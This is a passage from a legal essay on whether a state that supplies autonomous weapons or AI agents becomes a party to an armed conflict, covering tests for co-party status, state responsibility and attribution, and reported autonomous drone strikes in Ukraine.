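# Does supplying autonomous weapons or AI agents make a state a party to a war?

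## The question and the law that bears on it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has switched it on, selects and attacks targets without further human input. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. Armed forces already use some autonomous weapons and are exploring uses for AI agents in planning, intelligence and cyber operations. States have long sent arms to wars they were not fighting, and international law has rules on how this affects the sender's legal status. Whether those rules lead to the same result when the systems supplied can pick their own targets is a newer and less settled question.

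Suppose a state delivers two hundred small drones to a country at war with its neighbour. Each drone can search an area on its own and fly into whatever resembles the targets its makers trained it to recognise. The recipient's soldiers choose the area, launch the drones and then have no further contact with them. On the first night the drones wreck a truck and kill four enemy soldiers. A week later one of them hits a petrol station and kills three civilians. The neighbour's government declares that the supplier is now in the war.

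That declaration could mean four things. The neighbour may mean that the supplier has become a party to the conflict, meaning legally one of the sides. International humanitarian law, the rules on how armed conflicts are fought and whom they protect, settles that. Or it may mean that the supplier must answer for the deaths at the petrol station. The relevant rules are then in the Articles on State Responsibility, in which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out in 2001 when a state is responsible for a breach of international law. The complaint may instead be about neutrality, the status and duties of a state that stays out of a war between other states. Or the neighbour may be announcing that it will now bomb the supplier's drone factory, which would fall under the law on the use of force, chiefly the UN Charter.

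| Question about the supplier | Threshold | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it a party to the conflict? (international humanitarian law) | It uses force against the adversary itself, or takes a close enough part in the recipient's military operations | Humanitarian law binds it as a party and no longer shields its forces from attack |
| Is it responsible for a breach? (Articles on State Responsibility) | Conduct attributable to it breaks an obligation that it owes | It must stop and make reparation |
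| Has it broken neutrality? (law of neutrality) | In a war between states, it gives one side help that a neutral must withhold | The adversary may take countermeasures; the breach does not in itself make the supplier a party |
| May the adversary use force against it? (law on the use of force) | It has carried out an armed attack, or the law counts someone else's armed attack as its own | The adversary may use necessary and proportionate force in self-defence |

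A state can meet one of these tests and none of the others. A country that fights off an invasion, for example, is a party to the conflict and has done nothing wrong. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which the states party to the Geneva Conventions have entrusted with explaining humanitarian law, says in *How is the Term "Armed Conflict" Defined in International Humanitarian Law?* (2024) that whether a state resorted to force lawfully has no effect on whether humanitarian law applies to it. The paper's starting point for ordinary weapons is that selling or donating military equipment to a party does not set off an international armed conflict.

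The reason for that rule is easy to see with a rifle or a howitzer, because the recipient's soldiers decide whom to shoot and the supplier's part ends on delivery. An autonomous drone makes this a little less clear, because engineers in the supplier's country decided what it will treat as a truck, and no soldier looks at the particular truck before the drone hits it. If those engineers keep sending new target data every week, the supplier is doing more than selling arms, and that may well matter more than the drone's autonomy.

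### The two elements of a wrongful act

The UN General Assembly took note of the Articles on State Responsibility in December 2001 and commended them to governments. They are not a treaty, but most lawyers now read them as a statement of customary law, which binds states without their signature. Under Article 2, in the United Nations' text *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state commits a wrongful act when an act or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Conduct is attributable to a state when the law counts it as the state's own.

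In the petrol station case, the recipient's soldiers launched the drone. Soldiers are state organs (people or bodies that belong to the state under its own law), so the launch is the recipient's conduct. Whether the launch breached an obligation is harder to establish, because not every civilian death in war is unlawful. Humanitarian law forbids attacks aimed at civilians, indiscriminate attacks, and attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain. It also requires attackers to take precautions. The delivery is plainly the supplier's own conduct, but it is harder to find an obligation that the delivery broke.

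Some lawyers think autonomy opens a gap in this law. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, points out that the people who launch such a drone choose a category of target rather than particular victims, and asks who then intended the deaths. He is mainly worried about blaming individuals, which is a serious concern because international criminal law generally requires intent. The concern is weaker for states because Article 2 contains no general requirement of intent, though a particular obligation may require it. A state can therefore be responsible for a strike that nobody intended, so long as the strike was its conduct and broke a duty such as the duty to take precautions.

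### The two kinds of armed conflict

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 apply to "armed conflict", a term the drafters deliberately left undefined. Earlier rules had relied on declarations of war, and a government could always claim that it was conducting a police action. The working definitions come from a 1995 decision by the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in the case of Duško Tadić.

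An international armed conflict is a resort to armed force between states, however small. Even a single attack that the victim does not answer is enough, provided that it was a hostile act and not a mistake.

A non-international armed conflict has an organised armed group on at least one side. The tribunal described it as "protracted armed violence" between a government and such groups, or between the groups themselves. The group must be organised enough to run military operations and hold its members to the laws of war. The fighting must also be intense enough to count as an armed conflict, and a single strike almost never is.

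Whether a drone strike starts an armed conflict therefore depends largely on who receives the drones. A state that launches them at a neighbour with which it was at peace starts an international armed conflict at once, whereas a strike by rebels on their own government only counts towards the intensity of the fighting. The ICRC's indicators also include a group's access to weapons and the type of weapons in use, so a shipment of autonomous drones to a loose militia could help turn unrest into an armed conflict without making the supplier a party to it.

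A state's support for a group can turn the fighting into a war between states if the state has "overall control" of the group, which is the test the ICRC uses. Equipping and financing the group is not enough. The state must also coordinate the group's military activity or help with its general planning. Supplying the drones would not meet the test, but helping to plan the campaign in which the group uses them might.

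### Weapons that select targets, and software that plans

The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, defines autonomous weapon systems as those that, after activation, "select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". Engaging a target means applying force to it. A sensor picks up heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, the system compares the reading with a generalised target profile, and a match triggers the strike. The person who activates the system therefore cannot know beforehand exactly what it will hit, when or where.

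A weapon can meet this definition without AI, as a landmine does. States exported mines for decades under the ordinary rule on arms sales, so weapons of this general kind are not new to the law. The definition also covers some automated defences, such as the close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a warship. Armed forces use these differently from the drones in the invented case. They mostly fire at missiles and other things that can only be military. Many stay in one place, usually away from civilians, and an operator watches and can call off an attack. A drone that searches for targets over a town, out of contact with its operator, has none of these limits.

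Remotely piloted drones fall outside the definition. Their operators identify the targets and decide whether to fire, according to the ICRC's *Frequently Asked Questions* on drones, and distance does not lessen the operators' legal duties. A drone that steers itself, or locks on to a target its operator has already picked, is not an autonomous weapon system for that reason alone.

AI agents are harder to define, and no definition is generally accepted. Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, a study for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, adopt a definition in which an agent performs tasks on behalf of a user, designs its own workflow and uses the tools available to it. They distinguish autonomy, the ability to act and decide independently, from agency, the degree to which a system can adapt to reach a goal in a complex environment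 with little supervision. A landmine has autonomy but practically no agency. Software instructed to disable an enemy's rail network might map the railway's computers, try one way in, fail, and try another. It would have a good deal of agency but contain no explosive. Rickli and Knappe hold that a human still sets the overall goal. Lawyers disagree about whether to class such software as a weapon or as something nearer to a member of the armed forces.

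AI systems can be more or less agentic, and many products sold as "agents" are closer to chatbots. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapon systems excludes tools that only advise a commander. Rickli and Knappe write that the US military reportedly used one such tool, Palantir's Maven Smart System, in its war against Iran. The system, which incorporates the language model Claude, proposed hundreds of targets, and US forces struck about a thousand in the first 24 hours. Ukraine's forces use another Palantir program, which marks the probable positions of Russian guns, tanks and troops for commanders in the field. Ukraine is therefore receiving foreign help with targeting during a war, although the help comes from a company and a human still chooses what to hit.

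### From hypothetical to practice

The invented case combines two reported events from the war in Ukraine. In June 2026 New Scientist published an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who described a test from about two years before in which Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front with a "Terminator mode" switched on. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the drones cut their communications link near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck without a human taking part in the final decision. Pilots then flew other drones over the area to check the result, which Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

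The public evidence for this is thin and comes from one man in the drone business. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially says it does not field systems that select and attack targets without human involvement. Drones that fly without a data link may also leave no operator logs or video, so outsiders may never be able to check.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New York Times, reports that Ukrainian experts found cameras and a small Nvidia computer, but no antennas, in the wreckage of this and similar drones. This drone's computer was not encrypted, so the experts could see the terrain images it navigated by, and they say they could tell from its code what kinds of target it had learned to attack. They believe that an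 operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and that the drone then picked its final target there, perhaps a propane tank. If so, it is a borderline case under the ICRC's definition because a human chose the station, but it probably still qualifies because the drone chose what to hit. The findings come from one side in the war, though New York Times reporters photographed the Nvidia modules inside two other wrecked drones.

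No foreign state supplied the drones in either event. The closest thing to foreign supply was the computer. Nvidia does not sell that model in Russia, but resale markets carry it, as Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. When an army gets a part through resellers, no state has supplied it.

Governments have meanwhile begun work on rules for the weapons themselves. On 21 November 2026, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular arms, ended a week-long conference in Geneva by agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. They left open whether the rules will be binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks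 on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations on limits to killing by machines without human control or accountability, but they fell short, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report.

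Even a strong treaty of that kind would settle only part of a supplier's legal position. Weapons treaties often ban transfers as well as use. The 1997 Ottawa Convention, for example, forbids its parties to transfer anti-personnel mines to anyone. A state that broke such a ban would be responsible for the breach, but whether it had joined the recipient's war would be a separate question. No existing treaty deals with both supply and party status, for autonomous systems or any other weapon. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 governs exports of conventional weapons but has no rule on when an exporter becomes a party to a conflict. The Hague Conventions of 1907 set out the duties of neutral states, and the Geneva Conventions bind the parties to a conflict without defining how a supplier becomes one.

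## What makes a state a party to a war already under way

No treaty defines when a state becomes a party to a war already under way. Under the Geneva Conventions, several states can be parties on the same side, and the Fourth Convention mentions "co-belligerent" states without defining the term. Many lawyers now prefer the term "co-party" for a party that has another party on its side. A co-party has the same duties as any other party.

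*Identifying co-parties to armed conflict in international law* (Wentker, Jackson and Hill-Cawthorne, 2024), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, finds no explicit criteria in customary law either. Lawyers have therefore based their tests on the general structure of humanitarian law and on what governments have said about particular wars. Under all these tests, a state whose aircraft bomb the enemy alongside an ally's is a party, and a state that sends money, medicine or a general supply of arms is not. The tests give different results for help in between, such as lending an air base or helping to plan an attack.

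### The narrow view

On the narrow view, a state becomes a party only by using force itself. *Legal arguments and political cost*, Orakhelashvili's critique of the Chatham House paper, defends the strictest form of this view, in which the state's armed forces or other organs must actually confront the other side's. A state that helps someone else to fight is an accomplice and may be held responsible for that help, but it is not a party, even if it delivers weapons close to the front.

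He argues from the UN Charter that the only lawful way to fight on Ukraine's side is collective self-defence, for which the International Court of Justice requires the victim to declare itself under attack and ask for help. Governments have to take these steps in public and accept the political consequences, so he concludes that no state can become a party "by implication, stealth or through the backdoor". This shows that a state that joins lawfully will normally join openly. It does not show that using force is the only way to join, because whether the Geneva Conventions apply depends on the facts, not on whether anyone has followed the Charter.

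Other lawyers hold milder versions of this view. *Gulf States and Iran* (Redaelli and Bultrini, 2026) applies what it calls the orthodox view to the Gulf states that host American bases. On this view, if the United States attacks Iran from those bases, the hosts may commit aggression under the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition and still not be parties to the war, because they have used no force themselves. Experts working for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) reached the same conclusion in 2022 about Belarus, from which Russian troops had invaded Ukraine. They added that Belarus would become a party if people acting for it committed violence or otherwise took a direct part in the hostilities.

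Julia Grignon, in a 2022 brief for the French defence research institute IRSEM, agrees that providing arms, money, training and intelligence does not make a state a party. But in her view, a state does become a party if it lends bases for an invasion or for bombing raids, or if it helps to plan and supervise another state's operations.

### The ICRC's support-based approach

The ICRC came to the subject through a different problem. Fighting between a government and an armed group counts as an armed conflict only once it is intense enough. Suppose a foreign state refuels the government's bombers in the air but never fights the group itself. Its own dealings with the group would never be intense enough, so on a strict reading it could help fight the war every day without humanitarian law binding it as a party.

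ICRC lawyers therefore proposed, in articles of 2013 and 2015, that a state can join such a conflict through its support. Wentker and colleagues list four conditions, all of which must hold:

- An armed conflict with an armed group is already going on in the territory where the state steps in.
- The state takes action related to the conduct of hostilities.
- It does so in support of one of the parties.
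- It acts on an official decision to support that party.

Most disputes would be about the second condition. Cordula Droege and David Tuck, two ICRC lawyers writing in a personal capacity on the ICRC's blog in 2017, wrote that the support must directly affect the enemy's ability to carry out military operations, and contrasted this with the "mere" provision of training or equipment. Redaelli and Bultrini's examples of support that meets the condition are transporting troops to the front, supplying intelligence for immediate use in attacks, and sending staff who help to plan and coordinate operations. Droege and Tuck add that a state can lend soldiers without becoming a party if the receiving state has exclusive direction and control of them. The lending state becomes a party if it keeps enough authority over the soldiers that their conduct still counts as its own, and they contribute to the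 fighting.

The ICRC confined this approach to conflicts with armed groups. Droege and Tuck thought that similar reasoning "could apply" to wars between states, for example when a coalition pools its military capacities. But they required that this amount to a resort to armed force between states, which brings back much of the narrow view.

### Wentker's test

Wentker (2023) developed a test in *At war?* with the war in Ukraine in mind, and the Chatham House paper extends it to every kind of armed conflict. Under this test, a state becomes a party when its contribution is directly connected to harm to the enemy, it coordinates that contribution with a party closely enough to share in decisions about operations, and it knows the relevant facts.

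He starts from the idea that a state can join a war by doing something that would not have started one. Telling an ally where to aim an airstrike, for instance, might not be enough to start a war between two states at peace, but during a war it can be part of the fighting. It would also be strange to require a newcomer to create a second armed conflict to enter the first. The International Criminal Court reasoned similarly about armed groups in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader. It treated his group and the government of the Central African Republic as parties on the same side without asking whether each one's fighting was intense enough on its own to count as an armed conflict.

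A direct connection to hostilities is required because an armed conflict consists of hostilities, the acts by which the two sides harm each other. A state that takes no part in them is not a party. Hostilities include preparing and supporting attacks as well as carrying them out, but they cover much less than the whole war effort. Wentker draws the line by borrowing from the ICRC's guidance on when civilians take a direct part in fighting. He asks whether the act causes harm in one step, or forms an integral part of a coordinated operation that does. Delivering a missile or teaching a crew to fire it fails this test, because only firing the missile harms the enemy. For other kinds of help, the result depends on the details. Refuelling a plane that carries equipment between bases is not enough, but refuelling combat aircraft as part of a particular operation could be.

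Coordination is necessary because two states that fight the same enemy separately are in two different conflicts. Wentker looks for a share in decisions because humanitarian law makes the parties chiefly responsible for how a war is fought, which presupposes that they have some say in it. A state need not coordinate with every ally. If A and C each coordinate only with B, all three are co-parties. The Chatham House paper sets a looser requirement, "some degree of cooperation or coordination" that lets the contributions build on one another, which a state might meet with a smaller share in the decisions.

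The state must also know what its help is for. If a partner misleads it about how the partner will use the state's territory or data, the state does not become a party. The state need not intend to become a party, or accept that it has become one, because the Geneva Conventions apply even when one side refuses to recognise a state of war.

The tests give these results for some common kinds of help in a war between states. The ICRC column applies the support-based approach to such a war by analogy, as Redaelli and Bultrini do.

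| What the supporting state does | Narrow view, as Orakhelashvili states it | ICRC support-based approach, by analogy | Wentker's test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bombs the enemy together with its ally | Party | Party | Party |
| Helps to plan specific attacks | Not a party | Probably a party | Party, if it shares in the decisions |
| Lets an ally launch attacks from its bases | Not a party | Depends on how far its authorities take part in the strikes | Possibly a party, if it knows and coordinates |
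| Supplies the location of specific targets | Not a party | Probably a party, if the ally uses it at once in attacks | Possibly a party |
| Supplies arms or trains soldiers to use them | Not a party | Not a party | Not a party |

### When the recipient is an armed group

A state that helps rebels against another state's government, however, cannot be their co-party. Wentker and colleagues point out that any conflict between the two states would be international, and that an armed group ordinarily cannot be a party to an international armed conflict in its own right. The supporting state therefore either has its own separate conflict with the government or is not in conflict with it at all.

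This seems to raise the threshold for a state that arms rebels. It cannot become a party by the easier route of a coordinated contribution because, in law, a state cannot be a party to that war on the rebels' side. It becomes a party if it resorts to force against the government itself, or if it controls the group so closely that the law treats the fighting as its own. The result is a little odd, since arming rebels is usually harder to justify than arming a government. Kubo Mačák, a scholar of armed conflict, has challenged the premise, suggesting that a group that uses force jointly with a state can become a party to the international conflict.

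### What governments have said

The clearest American statement is a 2004 legal opinion written after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The government's lawyers had to decide who counted as a "protected person" in occupied Iraq, which under the Fourth Geneva Convention can depend on whether the person's country is a co-belligerent of the occupier. As Wentker recounts, they concluded that a state was not a co-belligerent if its contribution had "no direct nexus with belligerent or hostile activities". They classed Kuwait and Qatar as co-belligerents, saying both had let American forces use their territory as a base for combat operations, but not Ireland, Italy and Germany, which had only allowed stopovers. Kuwait denied having done this but did not dispute that it would have made Kuwait a co-belligerent.

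Congress later used similar language in its laws on military commissions, the tribunals that try captured enemy fighters. The 2006 act described a co-belligerent as a state "directly engaged" in hostilities alongside the United States or "directly supporting" them, and the 2009 act narrowed the second phrase to "direct operational support". These are domestic laws written for criminal trials, so they are weak evidence of international law. Together with the 2004 opinion, though, they show the US government using the idea of directness in three texts. The 2004 opinion is also hard to reconcile with the narrow view, since Kuwait and Qatar had not themselves used force against Iraq.

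During the Iran–Iraq war of 1980–88, Kuwait reportedly let Iraqi combat aircraft use its airspace and gave Iraq money and logistical help. Iran alleged that this made Kuwait a party to the war. The Dutch government disagreed because, in its view, Kuwait was "not directly involved in the armed conflict", and no state other than Iran treated Kuwait as a party. Wide-ranging help over several years was therefore not enough to make Kuwait a party, although some of it, such as the use of Kuwaiti airspace, was closely connected to the fighting.

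Since 2022 the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Poland and NATO's secretary general have all said that they are not parties to the war in Ukraine, or that they would avoid steps that made them so. Throughout, the five states have sent Ukraine large quantities of arms and trained its soldiers. Wentker applies the same reasoning to Russia's suppliers. Iran sent Russia drones, and Iranian advisers reportedly gave training and maintenance in Crimea, but he does not think this made Iran a party. Russian officials have accused the United States of taking part directly by using its intelligence to develop Ukrainian operations. The United States answered that the intelligence was not detailed enough for that, and did not dispute that the level of detail matters.

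Governments were just as careful in the 2026 war against Iran. On 1 March Britain offered help to countries "not previously involved in the conflict", according to Just Security, an American law website. It also agreed to let the United States use British bases for limited defensive strikes on Iranian missile sites involved in launches at the region. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) reads these limits as an attempt to help Washington without moving too far towards becoming a party. The Dutch government said that it was not involved either. It declined to say whether American aircraft bound for Iran had crossed Dutch airspace, according to Opinio Juris' *Neutrality in the Sky* (2026). Under Wentker's test, merely allowing such flights would not have made the Netherlands a party.

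Statements like these are limited as evidence because governments usually announce a conclusion without giving their reasoning. Wentker, for example, infers that states which joined the campaign against Islamic State and applied humanitarian law from their first strike saw themselves as joining an existing conflict. Ashley Deeks, an American law professor, has suggested another explanation, that some governments now apply humanitarian law to any single strike in self-defence. In his reply to critics in *Party Status to Armed Conflict in International Law*, Wentker accepts that the practice is only an implicit indicator.

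### Objections to the wider tests

Orakhelashvili first objects that the Chatham House paper is vague. It relies on phrases such as "some degree", and requires a relationship that would "warrant treating them as parties to the same armed conflict", which comes close to assuming the answer. He also doubts that there is any middle ground between being involved in fighting and not being involved. Wentker concedes part of this. He had hoped that general theories of causation would show how direct a connection must be, but they helped little, so the threshold remains approximate.

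Paul Berman, a British government lawyer writing in a personal capacity in *Party Status to Armed Conflict* on EJIL:Talk!, is less troubled, because much of humanitarian law requires case-by-case judgement. The narrow view requires it too. For example, if one state's officers choose the target and approve the attack, and an ally's pilot drops the bomb, it is far from obvious that the officers' state is uninvolved in the fighting.

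A low threshold could also widen wars. Berman observes that on Wentker's account a state can become a party to an existing conflict more easily than it could start one, even if its own forces never fire, and he regards containing conflict as a key purpose of these rules. In conflicts with armed groups, applying humanitarian law sooner can also lead to more deaths, because it lets soldiers kill enemy fighters in situations where human rights law would require them to attempt an arrest. Wentker and colleagues take this danger seriously and suggest strict criteria for counting allies' acts together. But they think the alternative carries the same risk, because a government that has to show a separate armed conflict for each ally will be tempted to lower the standard of intensity, which would spread the permissive rules further.

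The objection is also incomplete because party status imposes duties on a state. If a state helps to select targets but the law does not treat it as a party, it escapes the duties that a party owes to the civilians near those targets. I think this is the best argument for looking beyond the use of force, although it concerns what the law should achieve and needs support from state practice.

Orakhelashvili also objects to a single test for every kind of conflict, since different rules govern how wars between states and wars with armed groups begin. He has a point about the ICRC's approach, which was meant to deal with the intensity threshold. A war between states has no such threshold, or at most a low one, so the original reason for counting support does not apply there. Grignon similarly takes her planning criterion from a judgment about a state's control of an armed group. Wentker does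 not need to carry a rule from one kind of conflict to the other, because he reasons from hostilities, which make up both. However, he derives his test from the system of humanitarian law before checking it against practice, and he admits that this brings in normative assumptions. Berman calls the criteria a helpful starting point and close to what states do, but adds that governments would not necessarily endorse every part of the analysis.

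### What the status changes

Once a state is a party, its forces must distinguish soldiers from civilians, take care to spare civilians and look after the wounded. Wentker and colleagues read the duty of "constant care" as also requiring a co-party to take feasible steps, in operations it has some involvement in, so that its partners spare civilians too. For example, it might share intelligence about where civilian buildings are or help to check a target. When several states contribute to one attack, each must weigh the expected civilian harm of the whole attack, not just of its own part. Berman questions whether party status adds obligations beyond those that states already have. Wentker answers that he adds none and only spells out what existing duties mean between allies.

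The state's soldiers also become combatants, whom the adversary may target under humanitarian law because they belong to the armed forces, whatever they are doing. The state's bases and equipment become lawful targets under the same law if they qualify as military objectives. Captured soldiers are prisoners of war. The captor may not punish them merely for having fought, and the ICRC has a right to visit them.

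Being a party to a war also has legal effects beyond the battlefield. The Montreux Convention, which governs warships in the Turkish straits, sets different wartime rules depending on whether Turkey is a belligerent. In Denmark, it is a crime to join the armed forces of an adverse party.

### What the status does not permit, and what does not create it

Becoming a party to a war does not in itself entitle the enemy to attack, though politicians often talk as if it does. It roughly did when a state of war allowed both sides to use force freely. The UN Charter's ban on force applies to each use of force, including force between states already in conflict, so the adversary still needs its own justification. If a supporter joins the victim of aggression in lawful self-defence, the aggressor gains no right to strike it, because there is no right of self-defence against lawful self-defence. The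 victim may, however, defend itself against a supporter that uses force on the aggressor's side.

Some lawyers hold that only humanitarian law governs force between states that are already parties to a war. Wentker rejects this because the Charter's prohibition on force covers individual acts and makes no exception for states at war. But both sides in a war usually believe they are acting lawfully, and commanders tend to rely on humanitarian law to decide whom they may target. A soldier whose government becomes a party is therefore in greater danger, whether or not the attack is lawful under the Charter.

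An adversary cannot make a supplier a party by calling it one, because the status depends on what the supplier itself does. If the adversary formally declared war on the supplier, that would at most create a separate war between the two states. Accusations still matter in practice because, as Berman warns, a government's own legal analysis may have limited value if its adversary reads the facts differently and responds accordingly.

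Breaching neutrality does not make a state a party either. Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, two American law professors, argued in 2005 that systematic or significant violations of neutrality could turn a neutral into a co-belligerent. They applied this by analogy to decide which armed groups the United States could fight after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and American courts and officials gave the argument some support. It has serious problems when applied to relations between states. Only neutral states have the duties of neutrality, so it would be awkward if breaching those duties ended a state's neutrality. The law also provides remedies against neutrals that break the rules, and these would have little purpose if the breach had already made the state an enemy. Wentker and colleagues add that neutrality exists to contain wars, and a rule that made every offender a party would spread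 them.

### When the status begins and ends

A state becomes a party with its first act that meets the test, though a pattern of airstrikes or regular deliveries of targeting data makes its status easier to prove.

A state stops being a party when the war ends, or earlier if its contribution drops below the threshold. A state that has flown bombing missions with a coalition and then only delivers aircraft to its partners is no longer a party, even though it is still helping them to win. Some scholars would require it to disengage more fully. Wentker instead proposes presuming that a state remains a party until it has visibly stopped or changed what it does, preferably over a prolonged period. Without this presumption, a state could stop being a party after each mission and become one again before the next, and the enemy would never know whether it could lawfully target the state's soldiers.

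A state that stops being a party must still care for the wounded in its hands, account for the missing and deal with explosive remnants it left behind. It is harder to determine when prisoners must be released, a problem Orakhelashvili illustrates with French soldiers whom Russia has captured in Ukraine. If France stops fighting, Russia may have to release them then, or only when the whole war is over. The Third Geneva Convention requires release "after the cessation of active hostilities", but does not specify whether that means hostilities with the prisoners' own country or with everyone on its side.

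## Weapon, agent or state organ: how the law classifies an autonomous system

The tests for party status, like the rules on responsibility, depend on what a state has done. Because the drone is autonomous, the attack on the petrol station can be described as something the soldiers did with a drone, or as something the drone did after the soldiers released it. Under the first description the drone is a weapon like any other, but under the second some rule has to connect the drone's conduct to a state.

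Suppose for now that the country at war built the drones itself and its own soldiers launched them, so that supply is not at issue. Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility attributes to a state the conduct of its organs, such as soldiers. Article 8 does the same for people outside those organs who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, such as volunteers whom the army sends across a border. Under Article 7, an organ's conduct in its official role is still the state's even if the organ exceeds its authority or ignores its orders.

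### Boutin's search for a human act

Several lawyers think attribution is simple because soldiers are state organs whatever they fight with. Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, takes this view of armies that use AI. Boutin (2023), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, thinks a lawyer must first identify some human conduct, because all the rules on attribution concern what people do, alone or in groups. She adds that this conduct must have caused the breach or contributed to it. On her argument, if an operator had no influence on what a machine did, the operator's conduct provides no basis for attributing the breach to the state.

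She has practical reasons for the doubt. Neither the developers nor the users of a trained model can usually explain its results, and it works faster than a person can follow. People who supervise such systems tend to accept whatever the software recommends, a habit that researchers call automation bias. An officer with a formal power to refuse may therefore have little real say. Boutin's answer is to look further back, to the people who chose the system and decided how to use it. She goes through four kinds of system:

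| Kind of system | Example | Human conduct that connects a breach to the state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The operator is in real control | Software that recognises objects for a soldier who can also see them | What the operator did |
| It fires by itself after activation, though the operator can override it | An air defence system in automatic mode | The decision to deploy and activate it, and the choice of its limits |
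| It only advises | Software that suggests targets to an officer | What the officer did, if the officer could really judge the advice; otherwise the decision to adopt the software |
| It has developed beyond human control | None so far | Perhaps none |

Boutin gives little weight to the operator's override in an automatic air defence system, because the operator has only moments to use it and hardly knows what is happening. The people who switched the system on and set its limits had more influence on the result. With advisory software, an officer who checks each suggestion against other information is making the decision. If the suggestions come too fast to check, she would rely on the conduct of the officials who adopted the software, because they had time to ask about its limits and risks.

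As a thought experiment, Boutin imagines a machine beyond human control, independent and perhaps sentient, whose link to any human decision is too weak to attribute its conduct to a state. She suggests that lawyers could then treat the machine itself as acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, within the meaning of Article 8. Article 7 might cover cases in which it exceeded its orders. She has doubts about this solution because it implies that machines are independent agents and so lends support to giving them legal personality. She would rather preserve the role of humans. Overall, she concludes that AI opens no "responsibility gap" for states.

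The proposal has another difficulty, which she does not mention. Article 8 requires instructions, direction or control, but she applies it to a machine that nobody controls. That leaves only the instructions, which may not have covered what the machine did. Zigane sees a similar problem with states that back armed groups, because it becomes extremely difficult to prove that a state directed a breach as human control over weapons shrinks and the software becomes more opaque.

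### Gaeta's reply

Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, rejects the causal requirement altogether. She relies on how the International Law Commission drafted the rules on attribution. Roberto Ago, whose reports to the commission are the basis of those rules, described attribution as a "normative" operation, meaning that a legal rule connects the person to the state and natural causes play no part. Ago relied on earlier scholars, including the Italian jurist Dionisio Anzilotti, who wrote that an act belongs to a legal subject "because it is attributed to him by a rule of law". The commission took the same position in its 2001 commentary.

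A state is a legal person without a body, so a search for physical causes would never reach it. On Gaeta's account, a soldier's conduct is the state's because the soldier was performing one of its functions. Soldiers who launch a drone in wartime are performing such a function, so the attack is the state's act from the start. What the drone then hits affects only whether the attack was lawful. However advanced the system is, it remains a tool of whoever uses it or, in humanitarian law, a means of warfare.

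Gaeta also finds Boutin's argument inconsistent. For automatic air defences and advisory software, Boutin accepts the decision to field the system as a sufficient cause of what followed. Someone would also have decided to field the machine beyond control, so that decision should be enough too. If causation is that easy to establish, requiring it makes no difference when somebody has acted. The requirement would matter mainly when somebody failed to act, but causation is hard to prove in those cases, which is partly why the commission left the requirement out.

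Another objection is that Article 7, the rule Boutin wanted to use, covers only organs, bodies that exercise governmental authority, and organs on loan from another state (Articles 4 to 6). It would not apply to a machine that came under Article 8 and exceeded its task. The commission's commentary narrows this gap slightly, because conduct under a state's effective control remains attributable even if the people concerned ignored particular instructions. This does not cover a machine that is beyond the state's control.

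Gaeta finds no gap in the wording of humanitarian law either. Its rules on attacks bind the parties to the conflict directly, so they apply whether or not a person picked the target. By contrast, the law of the sea obliges states to require the master of a ship to rescue people in distress, and lawyers now debate whether this applies to a ship with no master on board. Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, also makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". Some commentators think that this includes even what soldiers do as private individuals, so it clearly covers a launch under orders.

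Gaeta's argument on attribution is stronger, because the commission deliberately left out a causal test. But she and Boutin disagree less than her reply suggests. She describes Boutin's last category as weapons whose operator cannot intervene, although Boutin already attributes attacks to the state when the weapons run on their own after activation. Both would attribute the drone attack in the invented case to the state whose soldiers launched the drones.

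Causation can still matter after lawyers have settled whose conduct it was. Gaeta accepts that a particular obligation may require it. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, separates two points at which it can arise. It can be part of the rule that the state may have broken, or it can arise in reparation, where a state pays for the injury that its breach caused. Lawyers can therefore argue at either point about whether the connection is too remote.

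### Treating the machine as part of the state

Like Gaeta, Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, starts from the premise that a commander is a state organ, so the decision to field a weapon is enough for attribution, without proof of fault or causation. She then asks whether the commander should remain the link between the state and future systems that could change their own rules of operation beyond a fixed framework, and whose attacks nobody could stop. Existing weapons do not do this, she notes, because people define their target categories. Suppose that such a system passes its legal review and a commander uses it in conditions like those of the tests, but it still kills civilians. Pacholska argues that as long as the state's responsibility depends on the commander's wrongful conduct, the commander will have to face disciplinary or even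 criminal charges, which seems unfair.

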